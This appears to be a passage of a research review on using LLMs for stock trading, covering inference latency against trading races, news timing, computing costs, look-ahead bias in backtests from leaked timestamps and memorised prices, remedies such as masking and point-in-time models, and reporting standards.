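The fastest trading hardware does almost no computation. In a test by STAC (2024), a company that audits trading technology, a programmable chip took as little as 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) from receiving the last piece of market data to sending the first bit of an order. The test timed only the path through the network hardware and involved no forecasting model.

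A small forecasting model adds a few microseconds (millionths of a second). STAC also times LSTM neural networks of three sizes. On a programmable chip running Myrtle.ai's software, 99% of forecasts took less than 2, 3 and 8 microseconds respectively. NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* reports audited times of about 5, 7 and 16 microseconds for the same three sizes on one of its graphics processors (GPUs). These times cover only the last step, when a new price arrives, and leave out preparation the chip does between prices. Boosted trees can be just as fast. According to Converge Digest's *Myrtle.ai Hits Microsecond ML Latencies on Napatech SmartNICs* (2025), Myrtle.ai's software can run them on a network card in as little as one microsecond.

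Models take longer to process text than numerical data. A small classifier such as FinBERT processes a headline in a single pass, which usually takes a few milliseconds on a GPU. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 14 gigabytes. A chip that reads 1.8 terabytes a second needs about 8 milliseconds to read them, so a 50-token answer takes at least 0.4 seconds. The largest LSTM in NVIDIA's published code has 16.7 million parameters, few enough to stay in the chip's fastest memory between forecasts.

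Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, timed the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight LLM, on trading decisions without extended reasoning. The decisions took between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds. Extended reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, adds hundreds or thousands of tokens. *Late but Valuable* (2026) timed a commercial LLM on decisions about when to stop and accept an offer. The slowest 1% of calls took more than 8.6 seconds at low reasoning effort and more than 14.2 seconds at high effort.

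Frontier models at full effort can take longer still. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, measures time per task in minutes. It ranks Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at high effort settings as the most capable. The four fastest entries are low-effort settings of other models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### Races that language models cannot win

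Some trading profits go only to the firm whose order arrives first. If the price of a stock index jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date, and fast firms race to take them. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015. It used the exchange's record of every message, because ordinary market data leave out the orders that arrived too late.

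In a typical large UK stock, firms raced to trade first 537 times a day, about once a minute, and the winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. The fastest LLM trading decision that Kang and colleagues report took 386 milliseconds, at least 38,000 times that margin. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in the largest stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82% of them.

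Slow traders lose money to these races without entering them, because fast firms trade against the orders slow traders have left in the market at outdated prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the loss at about 0.5 bp of the value traded. A fund that trades once a month would hardly notice it. A market maker, who earns money by constantly offering to buy and sell, would be hurt much more if an LLM had to approve every price change, since the average effective spread (a standard measure of trading cost) was only about 3 bp.

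Earlier experiments on a simulated exchange gave every trading program unlimited time to compute. *Fools Rush In* (2019) added reaction times to that exchange, and simple strategies based on the list of outstanding orders could then beat slower, more sophisticated ones that used machine learning.

Kang and colleagues tested LLMs in a simulator of high-frequency trading, where faster responses get better prices, and found that gains depended on both speed and the quality of decisions. On data for Nvidia and Amazon from 5 August 2024, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 23.1% with a response time of 0.80 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost 12.9% with a response time of 0.39 seconds. Storing a fifth of the larger model's layers at lower precision cut its response time to 0.71 seconds and raised its gain to 26.5%. Doing the same to two-fifths of the layers made it faster still,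 but its decisions got worse and the gain fell to 12.9%.

Accuracy mattered more than speed in this simulator, but the result is weak evidence about real markets. The test covered only two stocks on one day, and a daily gain of 26% is implausible. Kang and colleagues also note that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds, long before any of these LLMs could have answered.

Most profits fade more gradually than in a race. Suppose the expected gain from a piece of information halves every h seconds as other traders act on it. A trader who acts d seconds late keeps

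share of the gain left = 2^(−d/h)

The table applies this formula to round response times for four kinds of model.

| Gain halves every | Small neural network (10 microseconds) | Small text classifier (5 milliseconds) | LLM, no extended reasoning (1 second) | LLM, extended reasoning (10 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 99.9% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 second | 100% | 99.7% | 50% | 0.1% |
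| 10 seconds | 100% | 100% | 93% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Prices also move for unrelated reasons during the delay. A stock with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 4 basis points in ten seconds, but such moves help a late trader as often as they hurt.

LLMs are therefore too slow for arbitrage between exchanges, most market making, and trading in the first second after an economic announcement. Their latency hardly matters for positions that a fund holds for days or months. In news trading, whether they are fast enough depends on how quickly prices adjust to a headline.

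### The first hour after a headline

Wang measured this for ten large US companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, between January and November 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model with a training cutoff of February 2026, picked out the headlines that reported a new fact and labelled each as good or bad for the stock. Wang then calculated how far the stock beat SPY after good news or trailed it after bad news. The returns after the first hour are net of 5 bp for each purchase or sale, and the t-statistics are in brackets.

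| News | Events | First hour | From then to the next day's close, after costs | Whole move, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings and company forecasts | 143 | +0.40% (2.0) | +0.41% (1.1) | +0.92% (1.9) |
| Other | 770 | +0.09% (3.0) | +0.17% (1.8) | +0.36% (3.5) |

Prices moved in the direction of the news within the first hour, and any further movement in that direction was not measurably above zero. Wang found the same result when repeating the analysis on all 56 stocks in the benchmark.

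The average gain of 0.41% per trade after earnings news has a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.3% to a gain of 1.1%. They therefore don't show that no gain remained. A true gain of 0.4% per trade would be excellent, but reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take nearly three years of similar headlines.

Ninety of the 143 earnings events came outside regular trading hours, and their stocks moved 0.68% in the first hour. Stocks in the other 53 barely moved (−0.08%). A trader who wants to capture that first-hour move therefore needs a live news feed and a way to trade before the market opens and after it closes, when there are usually fewer buyers and sellers.

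Even a reasoning model that takes 15 seconds uses less than half a percent of that hour. Its answer could still come too late if most of the price move happens in the first few seconds, and Wang's data are too sparse to tell. Five-minute prices were available only for the last 58 trading days, which included 38 earnings events and 231 other events. One-minute prices covered 15 days, with 11 earnings events and 56 others. Trading at the first five-minute price after a headline and holding until the next day's close earned 0.28% on earnings news and 0.07% on other news, with t-statistics of 0.6 and 0.3. Waiting up to an hour to trade made no measurable difference.

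### Reasoning while the market moves

More reasoning can improve an LLM's decision but also make it late. In *Late but Valuable*, the LLM chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning switched on, compared with 74 with it switched off. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort, though the late answers would still be in time for a trader with an hour to decide.

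*Agents Are Not Algorithms* (Cheng, Granger and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in a simulated market that kept moving while the LLM agents reasoned. The agents, built on frontier models, received tenders, which are offers to trade a block of shares on stated terms. The agents had to decide which tenders to accept and then close the resulting positions. The researchers varied how much the agents reasoned and how fast the market moved.

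Extra reasoning helped the agents choose tenders and carry out trades that depended on market conditions. But it also slowed them down, so they tried to accept tenders that had already expired and were left with shares they had meant to sell. Whether reasoning helped overall depended on how fast the market moved.

The baseline was a conventional algorithm with every rule programmed in advance. The LLM agent became competitive with it when ordinary software did the calculations beforehand and sold off the positions, and the LLM only judged the tenders. A firm that wants an LLM's judgement in a fast market should probably use it only for the steps that a fixed program can't do.

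### Ways round the delay

The simplest remedy is to run the LLM in advance. Annual reports are infrequent, so the LLM can score all of them overnight and store the results in a table. When a price changes, a small model looks up the score and combines it with the latest market data in microseconds.

Scheduled news allows a similar approach. Before a company announces its earnings, an LLM could work out how to trade at each plausible level of revenue, and ordinary software could place the matching trade as soon as the figure appears. This doesn't help with events nobody prepared for, such as a sudden resignation.

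A firm can avoid repeated work by caching an LLM's answer and reusing it whenever another outlet republishes the same story. Vendors also offer prompt caching, which stores the processed opening of a prompt so that later requests with the same opening run faster and cost less. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists a separate price for these "cache hits". Vendors usually delete these caches within minutes or hours, so prompt caching helps an agent that asks 20 questions about a report in one session more than one that returns to the report every morning.

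In distillation, a large model labels data to train a small one. A frontier model might label 100,000 old headlines as good, bad or neutral for the companies they mention. A classifier the size of FinBERT then learns to reproduce the labels, and the trading firm uses only the classifier on new headlines. Response time falls from seconds to milliseconds, and the classifier learns from labels that are far less noisy than returns.

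The small model inherits the large one's mistakes, though, and may fail on events unlike any in its training set. It also can't easily reproduce judgements that require comparing several long documents. If the large model's training data included what happened after the old stories were published, its labels may contain look-ahead bias.

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading systems, recommends distillation and describes cascades, in which a fast model handles routine cases and passes difficult ones to a slower reasoning model. A cascade reduces the average delay, but traders still have to wait for the slower model on difficult cases, which may also be urgent, such as an ambiguous takeover announcement.

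### The computing bill

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, convert the cost of running a model into the same units as returns:

inference cost in bp = 10,000 × dollars spent ÷ capital

Three small commercial models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored US stocks from prices or news. Their 808,800 scores cost $415.05, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that rate, scoring 3,000 stocks on each of 252 trading days would cost about $390 a year, which is 0.4 basis points of $10 million. Using only Luna would cost about $157.

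Frontier models charge more per token. Luna used about 1,780 tokens of input and 59 of output for each score. Prices differ between vendors and change often, so suppose that a frontier model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The annual bill is then

3,000 × 252 × (1,780 × $10 + 59 × $50) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $15,700

or about 16 bp on $10 million. At half the assumed prices, it would be half as much.

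Extended reasoning roughly triples this figure. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-Flash wrote about 890 reasoning tokens per score, and vendors normally charge for these as output. The same number of tokens from the frontier model would add about $34,000 a year. Chen and Wang found no reliable gain in net returns from the extra reasoning.

Long filings are affordable if the model reads each one only once. If an annual report has 100,000 tokens and each of three quarterly reports has 50,000, the filings of 3,000 companies total 750 million tokens a year. Reading them costs $7,500, and short answers add about $300. Having an agent reread every company's latest annual report each trading day would cost about $760,000 a year.

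| Annual workload for 3,000 stocks | Bill | On $10 million | On $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scores, Chen and Wang's average rate | $390 | 0.4 bp | 0.004 bp |
| Daily scores, assumed frontier prices | $15,700 | 16 bp | 0.2 bp |
| Daily scores with extended reasoning, assumed frontier prices | $49,000 | 49 bp | 0.5 bp |
| Every filing read once, assumed frontier prices | $7,800 | 8 bp | 0.1 bp |
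| Annual reports reread daily, assumed frontier prices | $760,000 | 760 bp | 7.6 bp |

Very long prompts can carry a surcharge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles the input price of its GPT-5.6 models for requests above 272,000 tokens and raises the output price by half, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Under OpenAI's rule, the input cost of sending three 100,000-token reports in one prompt is the same as that of sending six such reports separately.

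Trading usually costs more than computing. Chen and Wang deduct 10 bp for every purchase or sale. For each dollar of capital, their portfolio owns a dollar of stocks and shorts another dollar's worth, and it replaces up to a fifth of these positions each day. Closing old positions and opening new ones can require trading up to 80 cents per dollar of capital daily. At that rate, trading costs 8 bp of capital a day, or about 2,000 bp a year, which is more than any computing bill in the table. A slower fund that owned stocks without shorting and replaced half of them each month would pay about 120 bp a year. If that fund had $10 million, a $49,000 bill for daily reasoning would be a serious expense.

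An LLM signal that changes quickly can raise trading costs. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of each day's headlines, and the scores slightly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, so a cost of 2.7 bp per purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain, and the benchmark charges at least 5 bp.

The formula also gives the smallest fund for which a model can pay for itself:

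minimum capital = 10,000 × annual bill ÷ added alpha in bp

If daily scores with extended reasoning added 100 basis points of alpha after trading costs, a fund would need $4.9 million in assets to cover the cost of running the model. With daily rereading of annual reports, it would need $76 million.

*Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the same issue for LLM agents, whose running costs also include tools and continual decision-making. The total depends heavily on how often the agent makes a decision. If each decision takes 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, it costs 15 cents at the assumed frontier prices. An agent that decides once a week would then cost about $7.50 a year, less than 1 bp of a $100,000 account. Deciding every minute of the trading day would cost about $14,700 a year, nearly 15% of the account.

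Research can cost more than live trading. A ten-year backtest of daily scores for 3,000 stocks would cost about $157,000 at the assumed frontier prices, even without extended reasoning, and the researcher would pay again for every change to the prompt. Comparing 20 prompts would cost about $3.1 million, while refitting a ridge regression over the same period costs almost nothing. The expense probably helps explain why so many published tests use small models.

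## Audits of historical tests: leaked news and remembered prices

A backtest is unreliable if the model has information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade. A timestamp error can give the model a headline before it was published. An LLM may also have learned from its training text how prices moved during the test period, and correct timestamps don't fix that problem.

### Headlines that arrive too early

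US stock exchanges close at 16:00 New York time, and many companies wait until then to report earnings. Price data usually have one row per stock per day, and researchers often attach each headline to the row with the same date. A headline from 16:05 is then paired with a closing price from five minutes earlier.

Suppose a stock closes at $100 on Tuesday, and at 16:05 the company reports higher profits than analysts expected. The stock opens at $104 on Wednesday and closes at $103.50. A backtest that matches news to prices by date buys at Tuesday's close and gains 3.5%. A trader who read the headline and bought at the next open would have lost about 0.5%.

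Wang measured this error by applying a simple trading rule to 2026 headlines about the 56 companies in the benchmark. The rule is to buy a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and to sell it short after a headline reports that the company missed forecasts or cut its outlook.

| Average gain per trade | News matched by date, traded from close to close | News replayed by publication time, traded from the next open |
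|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 bp (444 trades) | −6.7 bp (458 trades) |
| Headlines from after the close (178) | +103.0 bp | −8.3 bp |

The after-close headlines account for more than the whole profit. If each led to one trade, those 178 trades gained about 18,300 bp in total when matched by date (178 × 103.0), while all 444 trades gained only about 14,200 bp (444 × 32.0). The other 266 trades must then have lost an average of about 15 bp.

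The error also distorts comparisons between models. With correct timing, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the tone of Wang's headlines had a RankIC of 0.021 for the next day's returns, compared with 0.005 for scores from a list of financial words. Matching by date raised these to 0.050 and 0.032. The word list with the timing error therefore looks better than the LLM without it, so anyone comparing two papers could mistake a difference in timing for a difference in models.

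Matching by date distorts the results most for earnings news, because 39% of the headlines with new earnings facts came out after the close, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings. When Wang matched headlines to returns by date, stocks appeared to trail SPY by 0.79% the day after bad earnings news. Measured from the next open, they trailed it by 0.08%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

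Much of the false profit comes from the outdated price. Wang also gave LLM agents the evening's headlines before they decided, but filled their orders at the next morning's open. For stocks with evening news, their decisions gained nothing over SPY in the next five days. The same decisions seemed to gain 0.53% when measured from the previous close, though with a t-statistic of 1.5, that gain could be due to chance.

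Leaked news is easy to prevent if the news data include publication times. Wang's benchmark shows a headline only after the minute it came out, and treats a headline with a date but no time as if it had appeared at the end of that day. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) groups headlines from 16:00 on one day to 16:00 on the next and counts returns only from the second day's close. Other inputs need the same care. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may revise its accounts long after the period they describe, and that an agent's stored notes may include information from after the simulated trade.

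Software can test for these leaks, but it can miss some if it checks the wrong days. Wang's test replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. When the test used days at fixed points in the period, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs because the agent hadn't traded on any of those days. When it used days on which the agent had traded, it caught all 48 leaks, with no new LLM calls.

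### The same errors in conventional models

Researchers usually test conventional models on an expanding window. For example, they train a model on data up to the end of 2018 and use it to forecast 2019, then add the 2019 data, retrain and forecast 2020. The model that forecasts 2019 wasn't trained on returns from 2019 or later, so it can't have memorised them. But its inputs can still contain information from after the trade.

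In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of model on large US and Chinese companies from 2016 to 2024, retraining them every year. In the correct version, a model used data up to one day's close and bought at the next day's open. They then introduced one timing error at a time, changing nothing else. The table gives Sharpe ratios for three of the models on 439 US stocks, with a five-day forecast and costs of 5 basis points.

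| Model | Correct timing | Averages that include later days | Buying at the open with that day's full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.68 | 20.11 | 22.33 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.57 | 20.68 | 23.40 |
| Momentum rule | 0.49 | 0.49 | 5.90 |

The averages include future prices when a program centres them on the current day, so that Wednesday's five-day average covers Thursday and Friday. The momentum rule doesn't use such averages, so this error doesn't affect it. All three models gain from the error in the last column, where the program picks stocks using a day's high, low, close and volume and then buys them at that morning's open.

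Some shortcuts did little harm. Buying at the same close that the model used as an input lowered the Sharpe ratio of US ridge regression by only 0.03, and scaling the features with averages from the whole sample didn't change it at all. Most researchers who saw a Sharpe ratio of 20 would look for a bug. Wang's 32 bp a trade is more dangerous because it looks plausible.

### What a model recalls about past prices

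Expanding windows can't keep later information out of a test of an ordinary LLM. Its developer trained it on text up to the cutoff, and a trading researcher testing it on 2018 can't undo its training on later text. A 2026 model tested on trades in 2022 may already have learned from many articles which stocks fell that year and why. A conventional model has the same problem if its features include scores from such an LLM, however carefully the researcher retrains it.

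The simplest test for this knowledge is to ask the model directly. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how named stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training cutoff of February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, and the interval (−0.05 to 0.55) included zero.

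Recall varied greatly between models. For 2022, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. More capable models may therefore need stricter tests, though four models are too few to establish a pattern.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about the period from January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how a stock had reacted to an event. A price answer within 1% of the actual price earned full marks, and one within 3% earned half.

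An LLM that can recall a price when asked may still not use it to trade. Wang had Luna forecast 20-day moves from the same data with and without the companies' names, and the names did not improve the forecasts. An LLM might also trade on a price it failed to recall when asked, since a failed probe, as Xu and colleagues point out, shows only that one way of asking did not bring the information out.

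Li and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they deliberately included the test period in the training data. They fine-tuned two small models on data about the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. On data outside the training set, the accuracy of both models fell by about a fifth. The models were tested on the same period before and after fine-tuning, so this is good evidence that training on a period can make a model appear skilled at predicting it.

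### Results before and after the cutoff

Published trading agents also do worse after their model's training cutoff. Li and colleagues ran five agents on Nasdaq 100 stocks, all using GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023. They compared April–September 2021 with July–December 2024 because the market returned almost the same in both (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' total returns were 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem) lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. TradingAgents still kept half its return, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they write that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff.

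*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used the same two periods but only five stocks: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. A publicly available system of LLM agents chose the portfolio once a month. The comparison included simple rules and Pitinf, a family of commercial models whose vendor states an effective cutoff of January 2020. Trading costs do not appear in the published method.

| Strategy | Return, Apr–Sep 2021 | Return, Jul–Dec 2024 | Change in lead over buying and holding (points) |
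|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 25.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Three-month momentum | 33.3% | 30.5% | −2.2 |
| Three-month mean reversion | 20.7% | 9.4% | −10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 21.3% | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 28.8% | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 46.1% | 23.7% | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | 25.1% | 24.8% | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | 31.3% | 32.1% | +1.3 |

All three ordinary LLMs beat every simple rule in 2021, when their training data could have included the outcome. In late 2024 all three trailed the momentum rule. The Llama models' training cutoff was December 2023 and DeepSeek's was July 2024, so DeepSeek's training data may have included some information about the first month of the later test.

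Memory is a likely explanation for the falls, but these comparisons can't prove it. Xu and colleagues point out that moving to a later period changes the market as well as what the model knows. Two periods with similar index returns can still differ in how easy they are to trade. Mean reversion, which buys recent losers and can't use remembered prices from the test period, still lost 10.8 points of its lead, while a moving-average rule gained 9.9. The LLMs' falls are larger, but the difference is too small to establish the cause from five stocks and one six-month period on each side of the cutoff.

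Benhenda also argues that larger ordinary models decline more because they memorise more. The table doesn't support this for Llama, since the 70-billion-parameter version lost less of its lead than the 8-billion one and earned more after the cutoff. The stable results of the Pitinf models fit the memory explanation better, but those models are proprietary, so outsiders can't check their training data.

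To try to separate memory from market conditions, Li and colleagues removed news events, replaced price histories with random ones and altered company data, then checked whether the agents' predictions changed. Between 69% and 82% stayed the same. This shows that the predictions depended little on the inputs, but an agent that nearly always recommends buying Nvidia would get the same score without remembering anything. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help to distinguish memory from a fixed tendency to recommend buying.

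### Testing only after the cutoff

Testing only on data from after the training cutoff is the cleanest remedy and keeps the model's full ability, but it leaves the shortest samples for the newest models. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so Wang had less than five months of clean data by 11 November. Over that period, a strategy needs an information ratio above 3 to reach a t-statistic of 2. Waiting several years for more data would not help much, because the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then.

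Older models have longer clean periods. Llama 3.1 now has almost three years, but its results are weak evidence of how current frontier models would perform. A few months or years may also contain only one kind of market. Of ten studies that Xu and colleagues could date, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

Outsiders usually can't verify the training cutoff that a vendor states. The cutoff also applies to one version of a model, so researchers have to check the dates again whenever the vendor releases an update.

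### Hiding names and dates

Masking keeps the long history but disguises it, which is meant to stop the model from recognising it. Wang's benchmark replaces tickers with codes and dates with day numbers, rescales every price series to start at 100, and hides well-known people and products in the headlines. Telling an LLM to ignore later events is a weaker safeguard. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites studies that found signs of look-ahead despite such instructions.

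LLMs can often identify a company from masked text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of masking earnings call transcripts. In the first, a small program replaced names, numbers and places with labels such as "FIRM_1", and GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of cases. In the second, an LLM masked the text and then rewrote it if another LLM could still identify the company, for up to three rounds. This reduced identification to 9% but took as many as 12 model calls for a transcript of about 9,500 tokens.

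Thorough masking also removes information that a trader would legitimately have. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people, which suggests deeper trouble at a failing retailer but may suggest good cost control at a very profitable technology company. Masking turns both announcements into "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees."

To measure the loss, they used calls from after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff, when the model should have had no memory for masking to remove. The model estimated the risk that S&P, the rating agency, would downgrade the company's credit within a year. When the model read the original text, a one-standard-deviation increase in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher probability of a downgrade. For the two masked versions, the figures were 4.7 and 4.9 points. When the regression also included the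 original estimate, the masked estimates added nothing measurable. Larger models showed a similar pattern. Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered more of the signal than restoring places.

If a strategy earns less once the names are hidden, the original profit may have depended on look-ahead, masking may have removed useful information, or both. Wu and colleagues tested for look-ahead directly by adding calls from the year before the cutoff, and the original estimates predicted downgrades no better in that year than after the cutoff. In this task, masking seems to have damaged the signal when there was little look-ahead to remove.

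However, Benhenda cites earlier work by Glasserman and Lin in which masking company names improved return forecasts from news, apparently because GPT's general information about a company interfered with its analysis of the headline. Researchers can find out which effect dominates by testing the model with and without company names on data from after its training cutoff, where memory of the outcomes can't explain a difference.

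### Models trained only on earlier text

The third remedy applies the expanding window to the LLM itself. A point-in-time model learns only from text that existed by a given date, so researchers can use a 2013 model to trade in 2014 and a 2014 model to trade in 2015. This removes memory of later events without changing the input, if the training text is dated correctly.

Old text is scarce, however. He et al. built a pair of models for each year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 models had only 7 billion tokens of text to learn from, so one of them was trained on the same text more than 70 times. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* also notes the work involved in selecting the text and retraining for every new cutoff.

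In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a larger series of models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with 4 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Across seven tests of language and common sense, the 2024 model averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 58.5% for a Gemma model a quarter of that size. The paper concludes that removing look-ahead lowers quality very little, but these results are less favorable. The best version also followed only about 31% of the instructions in a standard test, so it would make a poor trading agent.

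Look-ahead seems to matter less when models are used to turn news into numbers. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues computed embeddings of Dow Jones news and used them to build monthly portfolios for 2014 to May 2020. Before trading costs, the point-in-time models had Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, close to those of versions trained on text up to 2024. Similarly, He and colleagues found that one of their models matched Llama 3.1 at predicting next-day returns from news, and they concluded that look-ahead is modest in this use.

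That conclusion may not extend to frontier models. The comparison by Kelly, Schwab and colleagues used only 4-billion-parameter models, and in Wang's probe a model of nearly that size recalled almost nothing about 2022. A model that can't recall what happened after a trade date gains little advantage from having trained on it. Both studies also fitted a return model to embeddings, where memorised prices are less likely to influence a trade than when an agent is asked whether to buy Nvidia.

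No point-in-time model in these studies is nearly as capable as a frontier model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own models and presents them as a conservative lower bound. If a small point-in-time model makes money in a backtest, memory can't be the reason, but if it fails, a stronger model might still succeed. For now, a researcher who wants to test a frontier model without altering its input has to wait for new data.

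### Reporting standards

Readers can judge these problems only if studies report enough detail, and most don't. Xu and colleagues checked 18 LLM trading papers from 2022 to 2026 against six minimum requirements. The table shows five of these requirements and leaves out papers to which a requirement didn't apply.

| What the paper should report | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each input became available and when orders were filled | 0 | 14 | 0 |
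| Each model's version and training cutoff, or another control for memory, in every test | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How and when the researchers chose the assets, and what happened to those that dropped out | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Commission and at least one other trading cost | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How the researchers chose the final set-up, with at least three complete reruns | 0 | 15 | 1 |

Only four papers met the sixth requirement, which was to give separate results for at least two market periods. Xu and colleagues picked the papers by hand, so the counts don't represent the whole field, and a missing detail doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Some of the reported details are worrying, though. FinCon, one of the agents that Li and colleagues tested, considered only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods. A trader at the start of the test could not have known which stocks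 would qualify.

*The Alpha Illusion*, a May 2026 paper by Ye, Han and colleagues, proposes six minimum reporting protocols for LLM trading studies. These are meant to make clear whether a paper offers a historical backtest, a prototype, a strategy fit for real money or proof that an LLM can trade by itself. Reviewers should then demand stronger evidence for stronger claims. A backtest on data from before the model's training cutoff could still show that a system works as designed, but it could not support a claim that the system is ready to trade.

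Trading costs and sample length matter as much as look-ahead. Xu and colleagues cite a test from *The Alpha Illusion* in which TradingAgents, run on five stocks for a year, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. With only one year of data, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues add that the published results aren't detailed enough for others to reconstruct the ratio.

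Ye, Han and colleagues expect some problems to remain even in a perfectly clean test. An LLM can sound confident without giving a probability that a trader can bet on, and its habitual preferences may amount to undisclosed factor exposures. *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, harbourfrontquant's newsletter article about their paper, describes the design it recommends instead. The LLM extracts information from news, filings and transcripts, a separate quantitative model makes the forecasts, and other programs control risk, position sizes and execution. Such a system is also easier to audit, because researchers can retrain the forecasting model on an expanding window and separately check whether the LLM's scores rely on memory.

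## Historical tests on prices and other numbers

Conventional models do best at forecasting returns from tables of numbers, so this task is a demanding test for any newer kind of model. The usual reference point is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), which used more than 900 predictors to forecast the monthly returns of US stocks.

### The conventional benchmark

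An ordinary regression on all 900 predictors did worse than a forecast of zero. Linear models with a penalty or fewer dimensions reached an out-of-sample R² of about 0.26%, while trees and neural networks reached about 0.33% to 0.40%, according to asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper. An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecasts and returns. A long–short portfolio based on the neural network's forecasts still earned a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 before trading costs, more than double that of a leading regression-based strategy. The portfolio weighted companies by market value, so small stocks didn't dominate it.

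*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) re-estimated many of these models for 1987 to 2021 and examined how far their Sharpe ratios can be trusted. Different stocks' features were strongly related. For example, in 62% of the stock pairs with long enough histories, the two companies' market values had a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative. Under these conditions, the paper provides no guarantee that the usual confidence intervals for neural networks are valid, but it does provide one for a corrected version.

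Newer tests find signals of similar strength. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, trained four models on monthly US data from 1995 to 2009, using 30 price and trading-volume features. Their average RankIC between 2012 and 2023 was 0.017 for ordinary regression, 0.021 for ridge regression, and 0.036 for both random forests and XGBoost.

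Trading costs can change which model ranks higher. In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026), a neural network had a higher Sharpe ratio than XGBoost before costs (1.31 against 1.02). But it traded more, and after costs of 5 bp per unit of turnover, XGBoost was slightly ahead (0.62 against 0.58). *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* (2026) compared fifteen model designs on daily stock returns from 2020 to 2024. Only a few passed checks that included trading costs, weighting by company size and factor-adjusted alpha. A ridge model still had a positive Sharpe ratio after costs of 20 bp, while an ordinary regression that had performed well before costs lost its advantage.

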